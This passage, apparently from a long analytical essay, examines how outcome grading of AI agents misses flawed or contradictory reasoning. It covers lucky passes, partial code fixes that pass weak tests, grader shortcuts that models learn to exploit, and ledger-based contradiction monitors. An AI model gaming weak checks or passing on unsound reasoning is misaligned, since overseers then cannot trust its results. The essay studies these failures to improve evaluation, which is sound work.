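The second threshold reportedly filters out 21.2% of "lucky passes". The phrase is ambiguous, but it most likely means that about a fifth of the runs with a good enough result fell short on process. That is slightly below GPT-5's 27% in the earlier study, but the two studies count different things, so the difference doesn't show that newer models reason more soundly. In one lucky pass, an agent got a perfect result but a process score of 0.38, after spending turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches. Such a run could score low on process even if all its premises were true.

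An agent can also pass after relying on a false date in one turn. If it scores 0 on that turn and 0.70 on the other nineteen, its average is 0.665, which is high enough to pass.

The cutoff probably matters a lot. On the tasks without images or video, 12 of the 20 models had average process scores below 0.60, and the best averaged 0.67, so a small change in the cutoff could move many runs across it. Wu and colleagues regraded the same traces with four judge models and found that the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.81. That suggests the judges largely agree on which runs are better, but a judge that scored every run 0.05 lower would correlate just as well and fail more runs.

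### Right answers with wrong steps

The most alarming figures for reasoning itself come from single answers to questions, which are easier to grade than long runs. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) opens with the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes that the product is 12. The product is 16, so the model made two mistakes that cancelled out and gave the correct answer.

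By Advani's standard, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's right answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. Advani collected 10,734 traces from these three small models, which date from 2023 and 2024. The questions covered grade-school mathematics, science, and general knowledge that requires combining several facts. Three judge models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8.

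One wrong step lowers the average score more in a short trace than in a long one. With a cutoff of 0.8, a trace with one wrong step out of three averages 0.67 and counts as flawed, while a trace with one wrong step out of six averages 0.83 and passes. Advani tried cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed errors and false alarms, but no cutoff on an average removes this dependence on length.

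The judges may also have been too strict. Between 44% and 63% of right answers to the mathematics problems counted as flawed. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, annotators found a wrong step in at most about a fifth of right answers to similar problems, even though a single wrong step was enough to count. Differences in the models and their training could explain part of the gap. Advani's three judge models agreed fairly well with one another (a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps), but that doesn't show that people would agree with them.

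Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. Without special prompting, about 60% were calculation errors, 25% were fabricated information and 14% were invalid inferences. Contradictions had no separate category. Advani lists as a limitation that averaging step scores can miss failures of a trace as a whole. A contradiction between two steps that each look plausible is one such failure. The paper discusses agents, but its small models answered separate questions instead of working through a task with tools, so the percentages don't describe runs with several decisions.

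*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* made a similar comparison with larger models. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. When a model rightly rejected a buggy program, GPT-4o compared the model's rationale with the known type of bug. The models identified the right type in 38% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model and task set, and described the right symptom, such as an incorrect output, in more than 90%.

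Mismatched diagnoses were recorded in a quarter to three-fifths of right rejections. Some are surely real misdiagnoses, but others are disagreements about what to call the same bug, because the categories are narrow. In the paper's own example of a mismatch, a function that should count digits stops its loop when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's rationale identifies that condition and gives the correct repair, which is to continue the loop until 0. It still counts as a mismatch because the model classified the bug as missing logic, while the assigned label was a misused value.

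### Reasons that point to a different answer

A rationale may also fail to support its conclusion. Checking for this is narrower than checking whether every step is true, because a valid argument can start from a false premise.

The code-review study also had GPT-4o check whether each rationale matched its verdict. When asked for a verdict and an explanation, GPT-4o gave 24 contradictory or unclear rationales across the three sets of tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 185. Each model reviewed a little over 1,400 programs, so the rates were less than 2% for GPT-4o and about 13% for Gemini. Asking for a repaired program as well raised GPT-4o's count to 39 and lowered Gemini's to 128, so requiring a longer response had no consistent effect on how coherent the explanations were.

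The two models also tended to err in opposite directions. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program while explaining why the program was fine. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted a program while describing a defect.

These counts combine right and wrong verdicts, so they don't show how many right verdicts had contradictory reasons. This matters because GPT-4o often rejected correct programs. If it rejects a correct program but explains that the program works, outcome grading already catches the wrong verdict. But outcome grading would pass a run that rejected a buggy program with the same explanation.

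Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, do separate the two. They collected about 65,000 traces from six models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly on history, geography and politics, in six languages. They translated the traces into English where necessary and removed the final answer from each one. Llama 4 Scout then judged which option the remaining reasoning supported. They used no score or threshold, and counted a trace as faulty if the judge picked a different option from the model's answer or couldn't tell.

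Among traces with right answers, 0.6% to 2.7% failed this test in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian, depending on the model and language, meaning that their reasoning didn't support their conclusion. In Korean, 6.3% to 8.9% failed. The rates were much higher for wrong answers, ranging from 3.4% to 28.1% across all six languages.

These rates are far below Advani's partly because the test is much easier to pass. The judge model had to choose the option that the trace most likely supported, even if the support was weak or confused. A trace full of false claims therefore passes as long as they clearly support the answer. In the example of 15% of 80, both steps are wrong, but anyone reading them would still pick 12.

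The measurements are also rough. Ovalle and colleagues compared the judge model with people on only 24 traces, and it chose the same answer as they did on 15. In one published example, the trace explicitly rejects option A and settles on D, yet the judge model picked A. With errors like that, the difference between a 1% rate and a 2% rate means little. Translation problems might partly explain the high Korean figures, since the team manually checked translation quality on 30 Spanish traces but no Korean ones.

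This study comes closest to counting contradictions among a model's own claims. Its list of reasoning errors includes contradictions, defined as statements within a trace that cannot all be true. Contradictions were less common than vague facts and unsupported claims, which accounted for 24% and 23%. But each trace answers a single question, so even a separate count of contradictions would not show whether a model gave incompatible reasons for different decisions.

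### Contradictions between decisions

No published study appears to measure how often agents make every decision correctly while relying on contradictory premises, though a brief search could easily have missed one. The figures above count policy breaches, flawed steps, wasted effort and unsupported conclusions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* counts self-contradictions, but only within single rationales from agents that failed.

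*OpenClawBench* (2026) studies a closer setting. It collects traces from a working agent system and labels where a run first becomes unreliable and what kind of anomaly occurs, including in runs that pass the benchmark's test of success. It calls the difference between the test results and the anomaly labels the "Outcome–Process Gap". The paper shows that a passing run can contain an anomaly, but anomalies are a much broader category than contradictions between premises, so their frequency could not be used as the missing rate of contradictions in passing runs.

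A direct study would take runs in which every decision is right, collect the premises from all the rationales in each run, exclude any that the agent had withdrawn, and check whether the rest can be true together. Without such a study, existing data can give at most an upper limit. Contradictory premises always include at least one false one, so the share of passing runs with a contradiction cannot be higher than the share with a false premise.

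It is hard to find even an upper limit on how often agents' passing runs contain contradictions. Cao and colleagues' checks miss false premises that never reach the customer, and Advani uses averages, which can miss a wrong step in a long trace. Uesato and colleagues' annotators looked for any wrong step. If they missed none, at most 3.4% of the best system's correct answers came from reasoning with contradictions. The limit could be much higher for agents, which often choose between only two options.

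## Does a contradiction matter if every decision so far was right?

One objection to reading an agent's rationales is that users care about outcomes. A customer wants the correct refund and a company wants working software, and neither is worse off because the agent contradicted itself along the way. On this view, a contradiction can do harm only by eventually causing a wrong decision, which outcome grading will catch.

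Much of this objection is right. A false date in the trace does no harm unless a colleague or another program reads it and relies on it. But a test stops after a fixed number of decisions, and a contradiction that "sooner or later" causes a wrong one may not do so before the test ends. The objection therefore depends on how often later decisions rely on the disputed premise.

### How long a test has to be

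Suppose that an agent holds two contradictory premises and has decided everything correctly so far. Let $q$ be the share of later decisions that depend on the disputed premise, so that the true version leads to the right decision and the false version to a wrong one. Let $h$ be the share of those decisions in which the agent uses the false version. The contradiction then spoils a share $qh$ of all decisions, and the chance that $n$ independent graded decisions all come out right is

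$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - qh)^n$$

If one decision in ten depends on the premise and the agent picks the false version half the time, 5% of decisions go wrong. A grader who checks twenty decisions will miss the fault with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, and one who checks sixty will miss it with probability of about 0.05. The table shows how quickly the chance of missing the fault rises as fewer decisions depend on the premise, if the agent still picks the false version half the time.

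| Decisions that depend on the premise | Missed after 20 | Missed after 60 | Missed after 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.36 | 0.05 | Almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| None in the test | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the most important because if no decision in the test depends on the premise, a longer test of the same kind never finds the fault, even if the agent will face such decisions at work. Something similar happens with code. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 122 "lucky passes", runs in which coding agents passed the tests but scored badly on process. One of the two largest groups consisted of partial fixes that passed because the visible tests were insufficient. Rerunning those tests would pass the same partial fixes every time. Ten tasks accounted for 63.1% of the lucky passes, so the frequency of lucky passes depends heavily on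 which tasks a benchmark contains.

The formula also overstates how well outcome grading works, because it assumes the agent picks a version of the premise anew for each decision. An agent might instead settle on one version and keep it for the rest of the run. If half of all runs settle on the false version, grading twenty decisions in one run misses the fault with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{20}$, or 0.56. Grading sixty decisions still misses it about half the time, because in the other half of runs the agent uses the true version throughout. The evaluator then needs to grade additional runs, since lengthening a single run helps little.

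An agent's other mistakes also make the contradiction harder to detect. A single wrong decision is enough to reveal it only if the agent is otherwise perfect, and few agents are. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its decisions wrong for unrelated reasons, and the contradiction raises its error rate to 14.5%. An evaluator would need about 300 graded decisions to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 10%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

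### When outcomes are enough

The calculation favours outcome grading when decisions are numerous and varied, mistakes are cheap to fix, and someone knows the right answer to each decision. An agent that handles small refunds for a large shop comes close to meeting these conditions. If 5% of its decisions are wrong, the first mistake comes at the 20th decision on average. A thousand decisions would include about 50 mistakes, which would cost $250 to fix at $5 each. Paying people to read a thousand traces would probably cost more.

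Rare or high-stakes decisions are different. The agent may not face a rare one until long after the test, and in a high-stakes one, the mistake that reveals the fault also does the damage. If the agent approves payments of 50,000 dollars, for example, the first sign of the contradiction could be a payment to the wrong supplier.

Labels are often the scarcest of these. If a company checks only one decision in ten, the visible error rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of decisions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake rises from 59 to 598. Labels may also cover some types of mistake better than others. Customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund but seldom when it wrongly grants one, so a shop that relies on complaints will hardly ever see the second type of mistake. This is consistent with the advice from Uesato and colleagues to rely on outcomes where a reliable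 and complete measure exists, but many agents work where there isn't one.

How much a fault matters also depends on its type. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search for and combine information. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with them were less likely to fail than runs with several rarer types of error, such as a missed check or a misread constraint. In the formula, the common fault had a low $qh$. A checker that weighted all faults equally would spend most of its effort on less harmful ones.

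### Conflicts that agents notice and leave unresolved

Sometimes an agent writes that two things in its situation conflict, then acts without resolving the conflict. Researchers described this pattern in June 2026 and call it *strained coherence*. Resolving the conflict means gathering information that could settle the question, arguing explicitly for one side, or changing the plan to accommodate both.

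In one example, the agent had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others. The task stated that nothing influences a variable called U. The agent's algorithm found two links pointing to U, and the agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint. It then wrote code that reversed every such link. It didn't rerun the statistical tests or consider whether the sample was too small or a hidden factor explained the links. The reversal removed the contradiction from the output, but the agent still didn't know what had gone wrong, and the run failed.

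The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Flagged runs failed 94% of the time and unflagged runs 46% of the time. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Sonnet's instructions included examples from three of the runs, but excluding those runs hardly changed the gap.

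This result supports reading rationales less strongly than it seems to. The percentages correspond to 15 failures among 16 flagged runs and 13 among 28 unflagged ones, so only one of the 16 passing runs had a flag. The experiment shows that unresolved conflicts predict failure, but it does not show that passing runs often contain them. If anything, it supports the objection, because outcome grading would have failed nearly every run in which the judge found such a conflict.

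A replication with Gemma4-31B gave a weaker result, partly because 13 of the 43 runs contained no written reasoning for the judge model to read. Of the 12 flagged runs, 75% failed, compared with 55% of the 31 unflagged runs. In a sample this small, that 20-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Three of the 17 passing runs were flagged.

The researchers did not compare the judge's flags with human judgments, so the flags might pick up something other than unresolved conflict. On the Qwen runs, counting the words that mark a turn in an argument separated failures from successes slightly better than the judge did, with a gap of 51 points instead of 47. The judge was more precise when both methods flagged the same number of runs, and it still flagged all eight runs whose wording the researchers had softened as a test. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to soften the wording and to judge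 the result, which may have inflated the agreement. Long, doubtful reasoning could still indicate a hard task, and hard tasks produce more failures with or without a contradiction.

That possibility is serious, because it affects much of the research on predicting agents' failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could use no information from the runs and give each attempt a risk score equal to its task's known failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Failure predictors are usually measured by the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, with ties counting as half. This predictor scores 0.90 over all 20 runs, but within either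 task it scores 0.50, no better than chance, because every attempt at the same task gets the same risk score.

The same thing happened with large collections of runs. A predictor based only on how often the same model failed the same task scored up to 0.945 overall. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that read the trace scored only 0.52 after two turns on one set of coding runs, rising to 0.65 after twenty. On another set, they stayed at chance. To show that unresolved conflicts do harm, researchers would need to find that flagged runs fail more often than unflagged runs of the same task.

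Another limitation is that the first flag typically came late, 83% to 84% of the way through a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which does compare runs of the same task by the same model, found a similar delay with a different warning sign. Failed runs strayed further from the standard solution than successful ones, but the difference was undetectable halfway through and became significant only after 75% of the run. Checking for conflicts may therefore be more useful just before an agent commits to a result than as an early alarm.

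Noticing a conflict and acting on it are also separate skills, at least when the conflict comes from outside the agent. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models computer tasks in which other agents made competing claims, for example that a deployment was healthy when the dashboard showed failures. The pass rate was 28.1% when the task only required an investigation and 11.0% when the agent also had to fix the situation. In a control group that only ever had to investigate, the pass rate hardly changed between the corresponding rounds.

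Lai and colleagues conclude that resolving conflicts is much harder than finding them. An exact test of the difference gave p = 0.052, so the evidence is only suggestive. The agents also learned from their instructions that the claims conflicted, so they didn't have to discover this. And because an attempt passed only if it met every requirement, tasks that required more actions had more ways to fail. The average share of requirements met fell by only 7.9 points, which could be due to chance.

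### Correct code that didn't last

A coding agent can write the correct code partway through a run and undo it before the end. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three agent systems. In two of the systems, 60% to 69% of failed runs edited the functions that needed changing but still produced a wrong patch. In 39.7% of 914 such failures in one system, SWE-Agent, the agent had reached the correct code and then overwritten it or switched back and forth between it and other code. On a second benchmark, which also covered Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, the figure was 32.3%.

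In the five clearest cases, the agent wrote a patch identical to the developers' own and later destroyed it. All five patches passed the full test suite when the researchers restored them. An evaluator who had stopped those runs while the patch was still in place would have given the agent full marks.

These runs show that a correct result so far doesn't guarantee a correct result later, but they don't show that contradictory premises were to blame. A program sorted the 914 failures by how much the agent's edits overlapped with one another and how often it edited the relevant files. A second person's labels agreed fairly well with the program's on a sample of 100 (a kappa of 0.80 for the three main categories), but neither method compared the agent's claims. An agent might delete a good patch because it adopted a premise that conflicts with its earlier reasoning, or because it misread a test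 result. All of these runs eventually failed, so outcome grading caught them, but it missed that the agent had already solved the problem. That matters to a developer because saving a working patch is much easier than teaching a model to write one.

A single correct answer can also depend partly on how the last few steps of reasoning happen to go. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took reasoning that had led two models to a correct answer, cut off the last tenth and let the models continue from there. Some continuations ended in a wrong answer.

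### Graders that are right for the wrong reasons

The best evidence that a model's reasons matter, and not only its decisions, comes from models that grade other models. Some reward models used in training now compare two responses, write out their reasons and then pick the better one. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models pick the better response for the reasons people give.

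They started with expert comparisons of responses and used GPT-5 to split each expert's explanation into separate reasons. Each model under test then had to list five reasons before its verdict, and a judge model matched them with the expert's reasons, one to one, so that a single vague reason could not match several. If $S_k$ is the total score of the best matching for example $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of reasons the expert gave, the *rationale consistency* over $N$ examples is

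$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

This is roughly the share of the experts' reasons that the model also found. Despite the name, it measures agreement with the experts, not whether the model's premises contradict each other.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. Both models correctly preferred the second response. o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four, and included that the first response broke the limit and never mentioned the product's name. o3-mini gave reasons that matched none of the experts', citing the second response's emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, which it didn't check.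 If the advertisements under such a heading had been too long, the same reasons would have supported the wrong choice.

Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. The example suggests a superficial check that happened to give the right verdict, not pretence. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. A low score isn't always a fault, though, since a model can have good reasons that the experts didn't think of.

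They then trained reward models in two ways. One version earned a reward only for the right verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts', so good reasons earned nothing without the right verdict. Rationale consistency was 25% before training. It fell to 21% with the first method and rose to 37% with the second, although both versions earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts during training. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% with the first method and fell to almost zero with the second. On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, the second method raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while the first lowered it to 16.8%.

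Finally, the two graders looked alike during training but produced different results when Wang and colleagues used each one to train another language model. On the creative writing portion of Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult requests, the model trained with the mixed-reward grader scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the verdict-only grader. On the other prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

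However, better outcome grading would have revealed at least part of the difference. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard comparisons not used in training, the smaller of the two trained models picked the right response 79.1% of the time after mixed training and 70.0% after training on verdicts alone. For the larger model, the figures were 82.0% and 75.7%. This fits the calculation well, since the poor reasons did lead to wrong decisions, but only on a test with enough cases that depended on them. It also means that the gain in creative writing could come from more accurate verdicts alone. The mixed reward also gave the model more information about each example, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coherent reasoning.

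When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for matching the experts' reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its own rationale.

### What training does with lucky answers

Outcome grades also shape later behaviour when developers use them for training, because a model rewarded for a lucky answer learns from the reasoning that came with it. The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training is robust to grading mistakes by a cheap judge model, though it doesn't examine which mistakes lead to which results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming tests that accept some wrong solutions with training on repaired tests, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The average effect on new problems was limited. Models trained on the unrepaired tests still improved, and the share of reward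 that went to wrong solutions didn't grow.

Random mistakes are fairly harmless because they tend to average out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that puts this in terms of

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With random errors, perfect learning remains possible as long as $J$ is above zero. But the paper's own subject is systematic errors, which recur for the same kind of answer and can delay training, stall it or make it collapse. A grader that always accepts the same shortcut makes such an error, and a model can learn to exploit it.

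Those three papers concern graders that accept wrong answers, while *FAPO* (2025) deals with right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. As judged by the model Qwen3-32B, these made up 20% to 40% of the right answers that various models produced in training. Early on, rewarding them helped the models improve quickly, since a flawed route to the right answer was often the best a model could manage. Later, it reinforced unreliable reasoning and held the models back.

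## How can contradictions be found within one run?

The parcel run's two delivery dates appear in separate rationales, so a checker has to collect the agent's premises from the whole trace before it can compare them. One way is to keep a *ledger*, a running list of the agent's current claims and commitments. A *solver*, a program that checks whether formal statements can all be true together, then tests the list. Some premises are hard to write in formal notation, and for those evaluators depend on judge models, which are much less reliable.

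### Keeping a ledger

The procedure has six steps:

1. *Extract.* List the premises in each rationale, along with any commitments, such as a promise to send a refund to a particular card. A language model usually does this.
2. *Translate.* Put every entry into a common form. "25 days ago", written on 28 March, becomes "3 March".
3. *Record.* Add the entry to the ledger with the step it came from and any evidence the agent gave for it.
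4. *Test.* Ask the solver whether all the entries that the agent still holds can be true together.
5. *Shrink.* If they can't, remove entries until only a minimal unsatisfiable subset is left.
6. *Check for a revision.* Search the trace for a place where the agent withdrew one of those entries and gave a reason. If there is one, mark the entry as withdrawn and test again.

After the agent has decided both requests in the parcel run, the ledger looks like this:

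| | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parcel arrived on 3 March | Agent, when approving the return |
| 2 | Today is 28 March | Date of the request |
| 3 | The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery | Shop's policy |
| 4 | The parcel arrived on 20 February | Agent, when refusing the credit |
| 5 | The shop pays the credit only if the parcel arrived after 5 March | Shop's policy and its promise |
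| 6 | A parcel arrives only once | Background knowledge |

The solver shows that these entries cannot all be true. To find out why, the checker removes them one at a time and puts an entry back only if the remaining entries are consistent without it. Entries 2, 3 and 5 stay out, which leaves 1, 4 and 6 as a minimal contradictory subset, meaning that removing any one of them makes the other two consistent. With $n$ entries, this takes $n$ calls to the solver. Each round finds only one such subset, so a ledger with several contradictions needs another round after each repair.

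The result has three members because the background rule is written on its own line. Writing the rule down is safer than building it into the notation because a reviewer can then see the assumption and reject it if the shop split the order.

The agent never withdraws 3 March in the trace before it uses 20 February, so the checker reports a contradiction. The checker can't determine which date is false. If the trace shows that the agent read 3 March in the carrier's record but gives no origin for 20 February, a reviewer can see from the source column that 20 February is the date to doubt.

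Programs recorded the reasons for their beliefs long before language models existed. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that, when it reached a contradiction, traced the recorded reasons back to the assumptions behind them, withdrew one, and dropped any belief that no longer had a valid reason. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) described a system that labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it followed and kept a list of combinations of assumptions known to be contradictory. This allowed a program to explore incompatible possibilities side by side.

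An evaluator can use the same record to see which decision to reopen after withdrawing either date. The approval of the return relies on entries 1, 2 and 3, and the refusal of the credit relies on entries 4 and 5.

Truth maintenance systems received these reasons in formal notation from the program that did the reasoning. An agent writes in ordinary prose, so a second model has to reconstruct the reasons and can get them wrong.

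### A test on puzzles

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested a ledger and solver on DRIFT-BENCH, a benchmark of 816 test problems. The problems involve scheduling events, seating people around a table, or assigning colours, pets and professions to four people. A simulated user reveals one to three new constraints per turn, for four to ten turns, and at every turn the model has to give a complete solution that satisfies all the constraints so far. Kawada tested four open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters.

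At turn $t$, an extraction prompt turns the new constraints into formal ones and adds them to the ledger $L_t$. Let $A_t$ be the model's answer and $\Phi(A_t)$ the same answer written as constraints. The solver then computes two indicators, where $1[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

$$I_t^{\text{contradiction}} = 1[L_t \text{ is unsatisfiable}]$$

$$I_t^{\text{drift}} = 1[L_t \text{ is satisfiable, but } L_t \cup \Phi(A_t) \text{ is not}]$$

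In one seating problem, the user put Karen in position 3 on the first turn, and Qwen3-8B moved her to position 4 on the fourth turn. The constraints were consistent with each other, but the answer broke one of them, so this was drift. The drift formula requires a satisfiable ledger because every answer conflicts with an unsatisfiable one.

Kawada compared four ways of running each model. In the first three, the model answered directly, reasoned briefly before answering, or answered with the ledger in its prompt. The fourth, MUS-Repair, also gave the model up to two more attempts whenever the checks failed. If the ledger was contradictory, the retry message contained the minimal unsatisfiable subset. For other failures, it named the type of problem. The table shows the share of turns with a correct answer and MUS-Repair's gain, in percentage points, over the best of the other three methods.

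| Model | Direct | Brief reasoning | Ledger only | MUS-Repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 27.9% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 38.2% | 6.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 50.4% | 53.7% | 68.7% | 15.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 62.7% | 8.7 |

The inconsistent subset, for which the method is named, can explain almost none of these gains. The check found a contradictory ledger once for Qwen3-8B, 212 times for Qwen3-32B, twice for gpt-oss-20b and four times for gpt-oss-120b. Answers that conflicted with a consistent ledger triggered between 5,300 and 12,089 alarms per model. gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose by 15 points over more than 5,000 turns, which two messages about contradictions can't explain. The improvement must have come from the other messages or from having more attempts, but Kawada did not test retries without feedback,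 so it is unclear which.

Contradictions were also bound to be rare, because the program that generated the problems rejected any constraint that conflicted with earlier ones. An unsatisfiable ledger therefore meant that it contained a wrong entry, and Kawada attributes Qwen3-32B's higher count to overeager extraction. Qwen3-32B's ledger became unsatisfiable on 87 turns, and on about 72 of those it was still unsatisfiable after retries. Retries seldom helped, perhaps because the ledger only grows, so a wrong entry from an earlier turn stays there. A real user who moved a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday would also make the ledger unsatisfiable, because it can't record revisions.

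### Why a consistent ledger is not enough

With repair switched on, 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were drift. A monitor that only checked whether the commitments were consistent with one another would have passed nearly all of these wrong answers. The benchmark's design inflates the share of drift errors, but the practical lesson doesn't depend on the exact figure.

An evaluator therefore also has to add each decision to the ledger and run the solver again. For example, the agent in the parcel run might promise to refund the customer's credit card and then issue a gift card. The promise is consistent with every other entry, so the solver can find the contradiction only after the decision to issue the gift card is added.

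Outcome grading would have marked these answers wrong without any ledger, because Kawada counts an answer as an error when it breaks the user's actual constraints. The ledger adds the explanation that the model's commitments were consistent and its answer broke them. DRIFT-BENCH provides little evidence about the opposite case, in which the decisions are right but the premises are contradictory. One hint comes from Qwen3-32B, whose ledger was still unsatisfiable on about 72 turns, while only 66 of its errors had an unsatisfiable ledger. At least six right answers therefore seem to have come with a contradictory ledger, although the extractor may have caused the contradictions.

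Kawada describes drift as forgetting, partly because accuracy fell so steeply as constraints accumulated. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth, and Qwen3-8B from 72% to 6%. However, a steady risk produces a similar drop without any loss of memory. If a model respects each turn's constraints 93% of the time, independently of the others, it respects all ten turns' constraints with a probability of

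$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$$

The same calculation gives about 4% for Qwen3-8B. The tenth-turn figures also come only from the longest problems, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for earlier turns.

Some of the errors may not involve memory. With repair, gpt-oss-120b solved 87% of scheduling turns but only 36% of seating turns. A model can have every constraint available and still fail to find a seating plan that satisfies them all. The retry message also didn't identify the broken constraint, and after it the models gave a correct answer on only 4% to 33% of the affected turns. As the next step, Kawada proposes checking each answer against each ledger entry and listing the entries the answer breaks, which is possible because each answer is complete.

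### Restating a constraint while breaking it

DriftBench, a separate benchmark with almost the same name, tests forgetting more directly. For *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) wrote 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, and asked seven models to develop a proposal for each brief. In the main condition, the user pressed for changes over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a side conversation to restate the brief's objective, constraints and banned moves, and kept the answer out of the main conversation.

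The models' last restatements of the brief were 97.3% accurate on average, but their final proposals often departed from it. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, found that the proposal stretched or violated at least one constraint in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs under pressure and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Forgetting is a poor explanation for these departures because the brief was still in the conversation. It may also be a poor explanation in DRIFT-BENCH, where MUS-Repair put the ledger in the prompt.

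A restatement of the constraint also helps distinguish drift from revision, because it suggests that the model hasn't abandoned the constraint. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt asked for the original constraints, and a model can recite those correctly after deciding to relax one.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 graded the same runs, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Llama as the worst model. Most proposals scored 3 or 4 out of 4 for adherence, and anything below 4 counted as a departure, so a slightly stricter judge changes many results. Of the runs Opus marked down, 91.1% scored 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly violating it.

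Human raters saw at least one outright violation in 30 of 109 runs, but the judge models' scores were low enough to indicate a violation in only five of those 30. They agreed with the raters that there was no outright violation in 77 of the other 79. The human ratings also support the main finding, since the share of runs with a violation rose from 7.7% when the models wrote a single proposal to 36.6% under pressure.

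### Judge models and correct answers

Kruthof could write programs to check only 104 of the 234 hard constraints. Agents' premises raise the same difficulty. A solver can compare two dates, but it can't evaluate "this is the simplest fix" or "the customer has misunderstood the policy" unless someone first defines those phrases. A judge model can interpret them without definitions. In passing runs, however, the decision is always right, which can make the reasoning look better to the judge than it is.

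Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured this effect with a test called VAIR, short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and introduced one of four flaws while keeping the answer:

- They removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on an invented premise.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
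- They replaced the solution with a circular argument.

Nine models graded 1,001 of these solutions from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. As graders, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%. The models also marked down roughly 3% to 10% of sound solutions.

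In one example, someone has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The student concludes that there must be 20 trucks, citing a made-up "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. The grade was generous but had some basis, because the student does mention that 20 and its double make 60.

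The clearest evidence that the answer influenced the graders comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues with four open-weight models. They took flawed solutions that a model had wrongly accepted, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. The models changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts.

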